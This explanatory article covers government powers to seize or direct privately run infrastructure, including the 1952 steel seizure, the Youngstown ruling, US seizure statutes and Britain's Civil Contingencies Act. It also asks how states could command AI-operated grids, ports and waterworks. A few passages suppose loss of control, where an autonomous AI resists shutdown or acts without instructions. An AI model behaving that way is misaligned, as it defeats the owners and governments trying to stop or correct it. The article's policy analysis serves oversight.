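# Government emergency powers to seize or direct privately operated infrastructure

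## What it means to seize or direct infrastructure

Emergency powers over private infrastructure let a government take possession of a railway, mill or network that a company owns, or order the company to run it in a particular way. In one of the best-known uses, President Harry Truman signed an order on the evening of 8 April 1952 that put the United States government in possession of most of the country's steel mills, about two hours before a nationwide steel strike was to begin. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the Secretary of Commerce then called on the presidents of the seized companies to serve as operating managers for the United States. The same men were still running the mills the next morning. The Court later ruled the seizure unlawful.

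### Title, possession and control

A government can take possession of a company's property without taking legal title to it. Legal title is ownership, or the right to possess, as a court would recognize it. Possession means holding the property itself, and an official can sometimes acquire it in law by serving a notice, without moving anyone into the building. Truman's order, reproduced in Truman Library's *Executive Order 10340*, gave the Secretary possession of the plants but left the companies' existing rights and obligations in force. Their managements went on collecting and paying out money in the companies' own names, and shareholders could still receive dividends. The Secretary was to return a plant to the company that had held it before once he judged that national defense no longer required him to hold it and had reason to believe it would run effectively without him.

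In a seizure, the state takes possession of a private facility, usually temporarily, while the company often keeps ownership. The seizure is nominal when the company's managers keep running the facility in the government's name, as the steel company presidents did.

A direction is a binding order telling an owner what to do with a facility that stays in the owner's possession. If a minister orders a power company to keep an old plant open through the winter, for example, the company still owns and runs the plant. A requisition is the compulsory taking of property, or of its use, normally in return for payment. It may transfer title, as when an army forces a depot to sell it diesel, or only use, as when the army takes a ferry for three months and then returns it. Requisition and seizure overlap, and legislators do not use the words consistently, so an official relying on a power has to check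 whether the particular statute transfers title, possession or use, or only imposes a duty to obey.

Effective control is the ability to make a facility run, change what it does, or stop it, within the time that matters. No court can confer it. Striking steelworkers have part of it because they can stop a mill they do not own. So does an intruder in another country who can open a substation's circuit breakers with a stolen password. A landlord whose tenants have changed the locks has title without control. The definition includes a time limit because the time available varies so much. A town with full reservoirs can wait a day for someone to find the pump manual, but a grid operator who has just lost a large generator may have minutes or less.

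### Three things a government may want

In an emergency, a government may want to keep a facility running, change what it does, or stop it. Truman wanted to keep the steel mills running, and he announced in his address that night that he was directing the Secretary to take possession of them "and to keep them operating" (Truman Library, 1952). A government with that aim can leave almost everything at a facility as it is. The threat in 1952 came from a dispute over the terms of employment, so the Secretary needed to set those terms himself, as the order's third section provided, but did not need to direct how the mills made steel.

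Changing what a facility does is more demanding. A government might want a phone network to carry emergency calls ahead of all other traffic, or a refinery to make more jet fuel and less petrol. Officials must find out what the facility can do, write instructions that its engineers can carry out, and check that they have done so. A direction is often enough if the company is willing, but seizing a facility from an unwilling company helps only if it brings in someone else who can make the change.

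Stopping a facility takes less knowledge than running it, and sometimes locking the site is enough. The government still needs the legal power to prohibit operation, and it must be able to reach a network's other sites, because the network may keep running from them after losing one. A shutdown also cuts off everyone who depends on the service, so the government may need a substitute ready before it acts.

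A mill stops when nobody tends it, so its owner can defeat an order to produce, or obey an order to stop, by doing nothing. Software may reverse this, because if a facility keeps running after everyone leaves, someone has to act to obey an order to stop.

### Six conditions of effective control

Whatever the aim, effective control depends on six conditions. A town's water company shows what each of them amounts to:

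1. Lawful authority: a statute entitles the official to give the water company orders, and a court will uphold them if the company sues.
2. People who carry out orders: the night shift at the treatment works turns up and does what the official asks.
3. Physical access: the official's engineers can get through the gate to the pumps, the valves and the chlorine store.
4. System access: somebody on the official's side has the credentials, keys and software needed to command the computer that opens the valves remotely.
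5. Knowledge of how to operate: somebody knows which pump fills which reservoir, and how much chlorine the water needs after heavy rain.
6. Another way to run the facility if the first fails: crews can work the valves by hand when the computer is down, or a neighboring company can send water through a connecting main.

If an AI model operates the facility, system access also includes the model weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. In manual fallback, human operators run the facility when the automated system is unavailable or untrusted, for example by working the valves by hand.

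A government rarely meets all six conditions from its own resources. In the 1952 steel seizure, the companies supplied the managers, access and know-how, while the government claimed the legal authority, a claim the courts rejected. Relying on the owner suits a government that wants production to continue, but works poorly when the government wants to stop something the owner is determined to continue.

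### How far AI runs infrastructure today

AI-operated infrastructure is infrastructure in which AI systems make the routine operating decisions and few people are able to take over. Both halves of the definition matter to a government, since a plant full of clever software and experienced staff is still a plant that people can run. It also helps to separate advisory tools from systems that act on their own, and there is a simple test for telling them apart: suppose the human does nothing. With an advisory tool, nothing happens. With an acting system, the change goes through unless someone intervenes. (Plenty of older equipment acts alone too, such as the relays that disconnect a faulty power line, but it follows fixed rules that an engineer can look up.)

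Most of the AI that staff use in electricity control rooms is advisory. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as decision support that gives operators real-time insights and recommendations but leaves the decisions to them. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the power industry, offers a tool that answers plain-English questions about alarms and picks out the critical ones. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory describe GridMind, a system they built to coordinate several kinds of grid analysis, as a co-pilot.

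CAISO, California's grid operator, also coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. In that role it receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generating equipment out of service, and another 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro reported that a group of AI agents now works through the next day's 500-odd requests in under eight minutes each night. Khuhro is a senior vice president of OATI, which built the software with CAISO, so the speed figures deserve some caution. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, apparently written at an earlier stage, describes only a pilot whose benefits depended on the prototype meeting its targets. In both accounts, the agents check, summarize and raise alerts, and human reviewers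 make the final decisions. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds the same limit across the industry, with utilities adopting AI faster for forecasting and planning than for real-time autonomous control, where its use remains small.

AI systems that act on their own do exist at the edges of the grid. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* covers software that automatically adjusts the heating and cooling of commercial buildings or moves consumption to cheaper hours. In RAND's model of a bitterly cold week in Europe, the heating-and-cooling software more than doubled energy reserves, so software in customers' buildings can have a large effect on a grid. RAND also ran thousands of simulations of a grid on which only some operators had AI. As the number with AI increased, the performance of the whole grid began to slip, and the operators without it struggled to understand what the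 others were doing. A government that seized one operator and ran it by hand could have the same difficulty.

Telecoms companies have handed over more control to software. TM Forum, an industry association, grades networks from Level 0 (manual operation) to Level 5 (full autonomy). At Level 4, the software detects a problem, works out the cause, and chooses and applies a remedy, while people still help set the goal. The grade applies to a single job, not a whole network, which company announcements tend to leave out, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026). NBN Co, the Australian broadband company, earned its Level 4 in June 2026 for handling one weather condition that bends radio signals. Its system predicts the loss of quality, finds the source, and applies a reversible fix, with no human involved in the standard routine. By that month, TM Forum had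 awarded 40 such validations to 17 operators. In the United States, T-Mobile's chief technology officer said the company's autonomous network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*.

Estimates for whole networks are much lower, and they vary. TM Forum surveyed 125 people at 80 companies, and 21% placed their company at Level 3 or above. Accenture, the consultancy, put 79% of telecoms companies at Level 0 or 1, a figure Fierce Network also reported. TM Forum's respondents graded their own employers, and the association itself considers its grading tool too subjective. An executive at Blue Planet, a software vendor, claimed in Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026) that one extremely large North American carrier privately admits to being between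 Levels 1 and 2. Vendors have an incentive to tell customers they are behind, but even in TM Forum's survey, about four in five respondents placed their company below Level 3.

A government may learn more from staff numbers than from the levels. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* reports that China Mobile attributes a cut of more than 30% in its back-office operations and maintenance workforce to reaching Level 4 in its operations centers. But the research firm TeckNexus tracked 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from exceptions, the cases that fall outside the normal routine, according to Telecoms Tech News. A government would need those reviewers after a seizure, and there may soon be few of them. The acting technology chief of Telenor, the Norwegian operator, has described as his distant ideal a network that runs like an automated car plant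 with 20 employees, and the analyst Roy Chua told Fierce Network that 20 engineers could be running a nationwide network within three years. With a staff of that size, the second condition would depend on whether 20 particular people came to work.

The grids and phone networks described here are not yet fully operated by AI, although some individual tasks inside phone networks are. None of these figures covers ports or logistics, and the level of automation in phone networks doesn't indicate how automated container terminals are.

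Regulators also lack full information about how utilities use AI. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year; known uses include inspections, outage modeling and customer service (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). Connecticut's attorney general petitioned for a review the following month. He knew that utilities there were using AI, but the extent was not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). The utilities themselves may not know much more. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. That is one person's judgement, but if it is right, a government taking over such a utility could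 not count on the staff to explain the software.

### Two answers about command

One view is that a state taking over AI-operated infrastructure could use force and law to gain effective control, not only legal title. AI systems run on hardware in buildings, need electricity that somebody supplies, and are protected by passwords that employees hold. A state can enter the buildings, cut off the electricity and put the employees under a court order. On this view, the same operators would run a seized network under a new authority, as happened with the steel mills.

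A judge can fine a company or jail a director who disobeys an emergency order, but an AI system running the infrastructure is not a party to the order and faces no penalty for failing to comply. A seizure gives the state, at most, the control that the owner had. If the owner's staff can no longer redirect the system or run the plant without it, the state will have the same problem. In the extreme case, loss of control, human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, and the owner may want it stopped as badly as the government does.

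The two answers hardly differ for CAISO's outage reviews, where people still make the decision. They differ more as the software does more and the staff shrinks, because system access, operating knowledge and any fallback for running the facility increasingly depend on the system the government is trying to command. An official planning for a particular facility can partly answer the question by asking who would be on shift if the software were switched off tonight, and how long they could keep the service running.

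## The steel seizure of 1952 and the president's power to seize

In the United States, an official who plans to take over a private facility must first find a statute that allows it. Truman's seizure order cited "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and his position as commander in chief but named no particular law, and the steel companies based their case on that omission.

### The wage dispute

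The steel companies' contracts with the United Steelworkers of America were due to expire at the end of 1951. *Analysis of Work Stoppages During 1952* (Herlihy, Tabroff and Willis, 1953), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' account of that year's strikes, lists 22 union proposals, headed by a wage increase. The country was fighting in Korea, and wages and prices were under government control. The companies made no wage offer, and officials refused to promise them higher steel prices to cover a raise.

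On 22 December, Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, and the union kept its members at work while the Board took evidence. In March, a majority of the Board recommended raises that would eventually reach 17½ cents an hour and a union shop, which requires workers to belong to the union. The union accepted the recommendations, but the companies refused them. In the last talks before the seizure, the companies offered 9 cents, and the union called its strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

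The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 already provided a procedure for strikes that threatened the nation. The president could appoint a board of inquiry and then ask a court for an injunction delaying the strike for 80 days. Truman declined to use it, arguing that it could not work quickly enough to prevent a stoppage and that the union had already postponed its strike for 99 days. His point about speed had some merit, since when he invoked the Act that December against a strike at a plant in Dunkirk, New York, that made pipe for atomic energy facilities, the court order came nine days later. But he could have started the procedure against the steelworkers in March, when the union already had a strike date.

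### Eight weeks of government possession

The Truman Library's press photograph *Charles Sawyer signs orders directing the 74 steel companies* (1952) shows the Secretary of Commerce taking possession of the industry by signing the orders. The company presidents became his operating managers and were to keep running the companies under his regulations and directions. The companies obeyed under protest and sued him.

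Sawyer had to rely on the heads of companies that were fighting him in court. The arrangement worked because the companies had never wanted to stop production. The threat had come from the union, which canceled its strike when Truman signed the order.

Even after the seizure, steel production depended on the union. On 9 April a federal judge in Washington refused to block the seizure. On 29 April another judge, David Pine, ruled for the companies (the Supreme Court dates his injunction to 30 April), and the steelworkers walked out at once. An appeals court suspended the injunction on 30 April, Truman asked the union to end the strike, and the steelworkers returned to work on 2 May. The mills stood idle for several days, although the government formally held them for nearly all of this period.

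Sawyer had meant to settle the dispute by setting wages himself. In early May, after agreeing to hear the case, the Supreme Court barred the government from imposing any wage increase until the Court ruled. The government therefore held the mills for another month without being able to raise wages, the one change it wanted to make.

### The strike after the ruling

The Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June. The government returned the mills the same day, and the union went back on strike. The stoppage lasted 53 days and directly idled 560,000 workers. Herlihy and colleagues attribute to the steel dispute roughly 24 million of the 59.1 million working days that the country lost to strikes that year. Lost production came to an estimated 19 million tons of steel. By July the Army's largest shell plant had closed for lack of steel, and the Secretary of Defense warned that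 the defense program was "grinding to a halt."

Truman asked Congress on 10 June for a law that would let him seize the mills, but Congress recommended that he use the Taft-Hartley Act instead. His staff then turned to the Selective Service Act of 1948, which allowed the president to take over a plant that failed to fill a government order. That power had not been available in April because, as the Truman Library points out, the companies had not defaulted on any such orders. In June the government began placing its own orders for steel, which would give it grounds for a seizure if the mills did not deliver. The press reported in July that a partial seizure was possible, but the parties settled before one took place. Truman's *Statement by the President on the Settlement of the Steel Strike* of 24 July announced that six major companies and the union had agreed on the main issues.

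### Justice Black's reasoning

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Supreme Court that a president's power to issue a seizure order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He then looked for each in turn.

Two statutes, the Selective Service Act and the Defense Production Act of 1950, allowed the president to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. Its lawyers described the Defense Production Act's procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. That may well have been true, but Congress had chosen the procedure, and the president could not replace it with a quicker one.

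Black also relied on Congress's decision in 1947, while it was considering the Taft-Hartley Act, to reject an amendment that would have authorized seizures in emergencies. He wrote that members apparently thought seizure would interfere with bargaining between companies and unions. Justice Felix Frankfurter added in his own opinion that the House had voted down such a proposal by more than three to one.

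With no statute to authorize the seizure, Black turned to the Constitution. He held that the president's power as commander in chief did not extend to seizing private property over labor disputes at home. He also rejected the argument that the president was only executing the laws, because Truman's order, like a statute, set out a policy, gave reasons for it and authorized an official to make rules under it. Congress could have adopted that policy, but the president could not do so alone. Black wrote that even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without authority from Congress, Congress had not lost its power to make laws as a result.

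The government also argued that the companies should wait and claim compensation later. The Court doubted that they could recover money for an unlawful taking, and it thought the damage to an operating business might be impossible to measure. A company facing seizure today can cite that part of the opinion when asking a court to stop the seizure immediately.

Frankfurter counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had authorized seizures, always with limits. Some of these laws applied only in war, some named the agency that would run the plant, and others set an end date. He left open whether a president could order a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Justice William Douglas reasoned that only Congress could authorize a seizure or ratify one afterwards, because the government must pay the owner and only Congress can raise the revenue.

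### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson joined the majority, but lawyers now cite his separate opinion more than Black's. He thought a president's power depended on what Congress had done about the same subject, and he sorted the possibilities into three groups:

1. Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest, and anyone challenging a seizure carries a heavy burden.
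2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," in which the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The action conflicts with what Congress has expressed or implied. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb," and a court can uphold the action only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond the reach of Congress.

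Jackson put Truman's steel seizure in the third group. It could not belong to the first, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it. Jackson also ruled out the second, because Congress had provided for seizing plants that failed to fill compulsory orders, for condemning property the government needed, and for handling strikes that threatened the general economy, and Truman had used none of these procedures.

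Suppose software runs a container port, assigning ships to berths and cranes to containers, with 30 people on site. The president orders the Secretary of Defense to take possession of the port and keep cargo moving. If the country is at war and the Army needs the port to ship equipment, the president can cite the U.S. Code's *Control of transportation systems in time of war*, which lets the president, through the Secretary, take control of all or part of any transportation system. The company could argue that a port isn't part of a transportation system, but Jackson's approach would favor the government.

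Now suppose there is no war, but the software has begun turning ships away for reasons nobody understands, and no law deals with the problem. The government would claim that the order belonged in the zone of twilight, and the urgency would strengthen that claim. If Congress had voted down a bill the year before that would have let presidents seize automated ports, the order would be in the same position as Truman's.

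The peacetime order is harder to judge, because the company's lawyers would argue that Congress was not silent when it limited the transportation power to wartime, and that a peacetime seizure goes against that choice. The government could reply that a law about moving troops, first passed in 1916, reflects no decision about faulty port software. The amendment rejected in 1947, by contrast, dealt with the very kind of seizure that Truman attempted. A court could rule for either side, so the government would have a weak legal basis for sending people into a port. Even if it won, it would have no more control over the software than the company had.

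### The case for Truman

Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. Vinson argued that Truman was executing laws that Congress had passed. In his view, Congress had approved and funded a large defense program that could not continue without steel, and the president was keeping the program running until Congress could decide what to do.

Truman's conduct supports that account. He reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, asking it to approve or disapprove. The order was temporary, and Congress could have ended it at any time but did nothing. The rejected amendment of 1947 is also weaker evidence than Black and Frankfurter made it, since declining to grant a power is not the same as passing a law against its use. President Franklin Roosevelt had also set a precedent in June 1941, six months before the United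 States entered the war, when he seized a California aircraft plant belonging to North American Aviation. Jackson, who was then Roosevelt's attorney general, had to explain in 1952 why that seizure was different.

Part of Truman's warning also came true, because the strike that followed hurt munitions production. People who think the Court should have allowed more room for emergencies can reasonably cite the closed shell plant.

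However, the majority had good answers to the dissent, which is more persuasive about the danger than about who had the power to respond to it. Frankfurter found only three earlier seizures comparable to Truman's, all between June and December 1941, and he did not think three cases in six months amounted to a settled practice. The dispute had also been building since November 1951, so Truman had time to ask Congress for a law. When he did ask, in June 1952, Congress turned him down. Its refusal makes it hard to argue that he had been holding the mills on its behalf.

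### Seizure powers in the U.S. Code

Jackson noted that in 1939 the attorney general had listed 99 statutes granting emergency or wartime powers to the executive. Only a few laws let a president take over a facility, and the table lists the main ones. The month in the last column is the date of the Code text.

| Power | When it applies | What the president may do | Payment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
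| Defense Production Act, title II | The government needs property for national defense | Requisition or condemn it | Just compensation | Lapsed in 1953 |
| Selective Service Act, section 18 (50 U.S.C. 3816) | A company refuses or fails to fill a compulsory order for the armed forces or the atomic energy program | Take possession of the plant, mine or other facility and operate it | Fair and just rental | In force, April 2026 |
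| Industrial mobilization (10 U.S.C. 4882) | War or imminent war, and a refusal to fill a military order | Take possession of a plant that makes military supplies, or could readily be converted to make them | Fair and just rental | In force, July 2026 |
| Navy orders (50 U.S.C. 82) | A factory owner refuses or fails to fill an order for ships or war material | Take possession of all or part of the factory | Just compensation | In the Code |
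| Transportation (10 U.S.C. 2644) | War | Take control of all or part of any transportation system and exclude other traffic | Not specified in the section | In force, August 2025 |
| Radio (47 U.S.C. 606(c)) | A proclaimed war, threat of war, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | Close a station, remove its equipment, or put it under a department's control | Just compensation for use or control | In force, April 2026 |
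| Wire communications (47 U.S.C. 606(d)) | A proclaimed war or threat of war | Close a facility, remove its equipment, or put it under a department's control | Just compensation for use or control | In force, April 2026 |

Under each of the three powers over plants and factories, the government can take possession only after it has placed a valid order and the owner has refused it or failed to deliver. A rated order under the Defense Production Act is a separate tool. The Navy power in the U.S. Code also lets the president take only part of a factory, which would suit a government that needs one production line.

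The Selective Service power is the broadest of the three because it does not require a war. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* includes a separate clause for steel, under which the Secretary of Defense can require producers to reserve a share of their output for military orders, and the government can seize the plants of any producer that refuses. That clause was already law in 1952. Since 1973, the government has had to notify Congress and wait 60 days of continuous session before placing an order worth more than $25 million. Either house can disapprove the order, though that provision is doubtful because the Supreme Court struck down single-house vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. The section still requires the president to consult the National Security Resources Board, which was abolished in 1953, so an official would first need to find out who now holds that role.

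Both the *Industrial mobilization* section of the U.S. Code and the Selective Service power make refusal a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Under the communications powers, the ordinary penalty for an individual is a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to $5,000. Larger penalties apply to people who intend to harm the country or help a foreign one. A large phone company could ignore a $5,000 fine, but the prospect of prison might deter its executives.

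Compensation also works differently under these powers. The president decides how much a communications company should receive for the use of its facilities. If the company thinks the amount is too low, it is entitled to 75% at once and can sue for the rest. The authority over wire facilities must end within six months after the war or threat of war ends, and Congress can set an earlier date. These provisions were still in the U.S. Code's *War powers of President* in April 2026.

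None of the powers still in force clearly covers an electricity grid, a waterworks or a data center in peacetime. Congress had factories and mines in mind in 1948 when it wrote of a "facility" producing "articles or materials," though a government lawyer might argue that a data center fits that description.

### How courts have read emergency statutes since 1952

The Supreme Court has sometimes read emergency powers more broadly. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), it used Jackson's categories to uphold most of the arrangements that had ended the Iran hostage crisis. It found that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) let the president cancel court claims on frozen Iranian assets and transfer those assets. No statute specifically authorized him to suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran, but the Court allowed it because Congress had long accepted similar settlements.

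More recently the Court has been stricter about large measures based on general statutory wording. In 2023 it held that a power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules in an emergency did not allow the government to cancel about $430 billion of loans. On 20 February 2026, it held by six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. President Donald Trump had justified them by citing emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The tariffs included a baseline of 10% on imports from all trading partners and reached 145% on certain Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

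The case depended on the meaning of "regulate." IEEPA lets the president regulate imports, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the majority concluded that a power to regulate does not necessarily include a power to tax. *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, treats this distinction as the core of the opinion. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito (National Agricultural Law Center, *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*).

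Most of the seizure statutes are safer on this point because they expressly mention taking possession or control. The tariff ruling is a greater threat to an official who has only a general power to regulate a company and tries to use it to run the company's facilities. A court might treat a seizure differently, though, because the Constitution addresses the taxing power separately.

Even a measure that courts eventually reject can last for some time. The lower courts that ruled against the tariffs suspended their decisions during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The steel seizure likewise lasted a month after Judge Pine's injunction. But a government holding a facility under a doubtful order still needs people to work there, and in 1952 the steelworkers walked out as soon as each court ruled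 against the seizure.

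## The Civil Contingencies Act and emergency powers in Britain

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* gives British ministers the kind of statutory power that Truman lacked in 1952. In an emergency, they can make temporary laws, known as emergency regulations, which can authorize officials to take private property. In a review of the Act, the UK Government (2022) described these powers as available when existing powers are insufficient. Part 1 covers planning by local bodies such as councils and fire services.

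### What counts as an emergency

Section 19 recognizes three kinds of emergency:

1. An event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare.
2. An event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment.
3. War or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom.

The Act defines damage to human welfare as death, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption of supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel, or of communications, transport or health services. It therefore covers power grids, waterworks and phone networks. Disruption can qualify whatever its cause, including a flood or a software fault.

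Part 1 applies to a threat to "a place in the United Kingdom," but Part 2 refers to the whole country, one of its four nations, or an English region. A minister would therefore struggle to justify emergency regulations for one village without water.

### Who makes the regulations

The King normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, a formal order issued on the advice of ministers. If arranging one would cause serious delay, a senior minister (the prime minister, a secretary of state or a Treasury commissioner) can make the regulations alone.

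Section 21 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 sets three conditions for making emergency regulations. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate an aspect or effect of the emergency, and the need for them must be urgent.

The second condition is the hardest to meet when a law on the subject already exists. A minister may duplicate an existing power only for a good reason, such as a risk of serious delay in using it or doubt that it would be effective enough.

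Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* also requires whoever makes the regulations to declare them appropriate, proportionate to the emergency, and compatible with the rights protected by the Human Rights Act 1998.

### What the regulations can and cannot order

Within those conditions, emergency regulations can do anything that an Act of Parliament could do. The Act expressly mentions the requisition or confiscation of property, and the destruction of property, animals or plants, "with or without compensation." Regulations can also ban travel, gatherings or other activities, override existing Acts, and let a minister or a coordinator issue written or spoken directions. An official dealing with a failing network would probably want the power to issue directions most, because nobody can predict on the first day every order the network's engineers will need.

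Emergency regulations cannot impose military service, ban strikes or other industrial action, or amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying them is three months, compared with three years under some American seizure statutes.

Courts can also strike the regulations down, because the Act treats them as secondary legislation for human rights purposes. The government's power to take property "without compensation" is therefore more limited than it looks. The European Convention on Human Rights protects property, and judges usually expect a state that takes it to pay a sum reasonably related to its value.

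Parliament's control depends on short deadlines. Ministers must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, so those made on 1 March end by 30 March, though ministers can make new ones if the conditions still hold.

### A failure at a waterworks

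Suppose an AI system runs the treatment works that supply most of an English region. After an update, it starts adding too little chlorine. The reservoirs hold enough clean water for two days, and nobody at the water company can correct the software.

| Test | How the failure fares |
|---|---|
| Serious damage to human welfare | Untreated water could make people ill, and shutting the works would disrupt supply. Both harms are on the list. |
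| Scale | The works supply most of a region. |
| Timing | Clean water runs out in two days, so the emergency is about to occur. |
| Necessity | Doubtful, because ministers already have powers over water companies. |
| Urgency | Two days leaves little time for a new Act. |
| Proportion | Taking control of the works until the water is safe would probably pass. Confiscating the company would not. |

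The need for emergency regulations is doubtful because the Water Industry Act 1991 already lets ministers direct water companies in a civil emergency, so a minister could use it to order the company to switch the software off. That power covers only water companies, however. If the firm that wrote the software or hosts it in a data center is not one, ministers could use Part 2 to direct that firm.

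A draft regulation might read: "The Secretary of State may direct the company, and any person who supplies or hosts its control software, to admit government engineers, give them the credentials for the control system, disconnect that system from the pumps and dosing equipment, and operate the works by hand."

That sentence would cover physical access and system access, two of the conditions of effective control. A second regulation could requisition water tankers. The draft might also require the supplier's engineers to report for work, since the 2004 Act rules out only compulsory military service and the Convention does not treat emergency service as forced labor. It could not stop the engineers from striking, and it would be hard to enforce against them if they lived in California.

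If the company had dismissed the last operators who knew how to run the works by hand years ago, the minister's order would be valid but nobody could carry it out. The region would need bottled water and tankers while engineers worked out the dosing.

### The Emergency Powers Act 1920

Until 2004, governments relied on the Emergency Powers Act 1920, which Parliament passed during a coal strike. The monarch could proclaim an emergency when people threatened to deprive the community of the essentials of life by interfering with the supply of food, water, fuel or light, or with transport. A proclamation lasted a month at most, and both Houses had to approve the regulations within seven days. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 keeps much of this design.

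Governments proclaimed 12 emergencies under the Emergency Powers Act 1920, all connected with industrial disputes. During the General Strike of 1926, the regulations let officials take possession of land, fuel and vehicles. Edward Heath's government used the Act five times in less than four years. The last time was in November 1973, when miners were refusing overtime and oil was short.

Ministers could not make striking an offence under this Act either, so they had to find other people to do the work. In the London dock strike of 1949, they sent in troops to unload the ships. Soldiers could learn that work quickly, but the army has no reserve of people who understand a particular company's control software.

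### Why ministers have avoided Part 2

Ministers do not appear to have ever made regulations under Part 2 of the Act. Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used other legislation. It imposed lockdowns in England mainly under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 for many of the other measures.

Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs in March 2020 that ministers had known about the virus too early for the 2004 Act to be a safe legal basis. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because section 19 does not require an emergency to be unexpected, although a government with time to pass a bill would find it harder to prove urgency.

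The 1984 Act was also more convenient for ministers, who could bring lockdown rules into force at once and seek Parliament's approval within 28 days. Unlike regulations made under the Civil Contingencies Act, the rules did not expire after 30 days. Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, argued in 2020 that the government should have used the Civil Contingencies Act because it gave Parliament more control, and that these safeguards were a reason ministers avoided it.

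In 2003, a joint committee of both Houses warned that a bad government could use the powers in the draft bill to dismantle constitutional protections. It wanted a list of Acts that emergency regulations could not alter. The final Act protects only the Human Rights Act and its own Part 2. As the Act is worded, a minister could therefore suspend other constitutional laws for up to 30 days. The main safeguards would be the proportionality test, the courts and a vote in Parliament within about a week.

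The record since 2004 fits Sumption's argument better than the committee's fear. Ministers who wanted to direct British Steel in April 2025 also preferred a new law, which Parliament passed in a day. But because the power has not been used, officials have no earlier regulations to copy, and no court has tested how far requisition can go. A department that may need to take over a network would benefit from drafting its regulations now.

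### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government is also seeking narrower powers that would always be available. In November 2025 it introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), which would extend the cybersecurity rules for essential services such as energy, transport, water and health. Part 4 would let a secretary of state give directions to the companies the bill regulates.

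In a factsheet on the Bill, the UK Government describes intruders who quietly prepare for later cyberattacks, and acknowledges that it has no legal power to direct the affected organizations. Part 2 would be hard to use in these cases, because an intruder who is only waiting may not yet have caused an emergency. The new power would let ministers order a company to take specific and proportionate action against a threat to national security. They would not have to make regulations first or ask Parliament to approve each order.

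An AI system acting without instructions could be such a threat. The minister told a committee that ministers could use the powers "irrespective of the actor" behind an incident (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026). He was answering a proposal for a register of hostile states, so he may not have had software in mind. MPs later rejected a similar register by 258 votes to 151, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

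Clause 53 would let ministers direct regulators as well as companies (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 53*, 2026). Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee data centers. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a data center would come under the rules if its computing equipment had a rated load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if it served only its owner. A foreign operator would also be covered if it delivered the service in Britain.

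In late August 2026, the government proposed further directions about suppliers. Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures* that these could extend to a ban on buying from a risky vendor. They could also require a company to remove a product it already uses, according to *What the Cyber Security & Resilience Bill means for organisations today* (2026) by the security firm NCC Group. A minister could then order a water company to remove its AI system, which would be useful only if the company had a replacement. NCC Group knew of only one use of the similar powers that ministers have held over telecoms suppliers since 2021. It expected the government to return with a revised proposal in the autumn.

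None of this was law in early September, when NCC Group expected the Bill to pass in early 2027 and the new rules to take full effect by 2028–29. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the Bill "upcoming" around the start of December, so an official should check its status before relying on any of these directions.

### Proposals for an AI shutdown power

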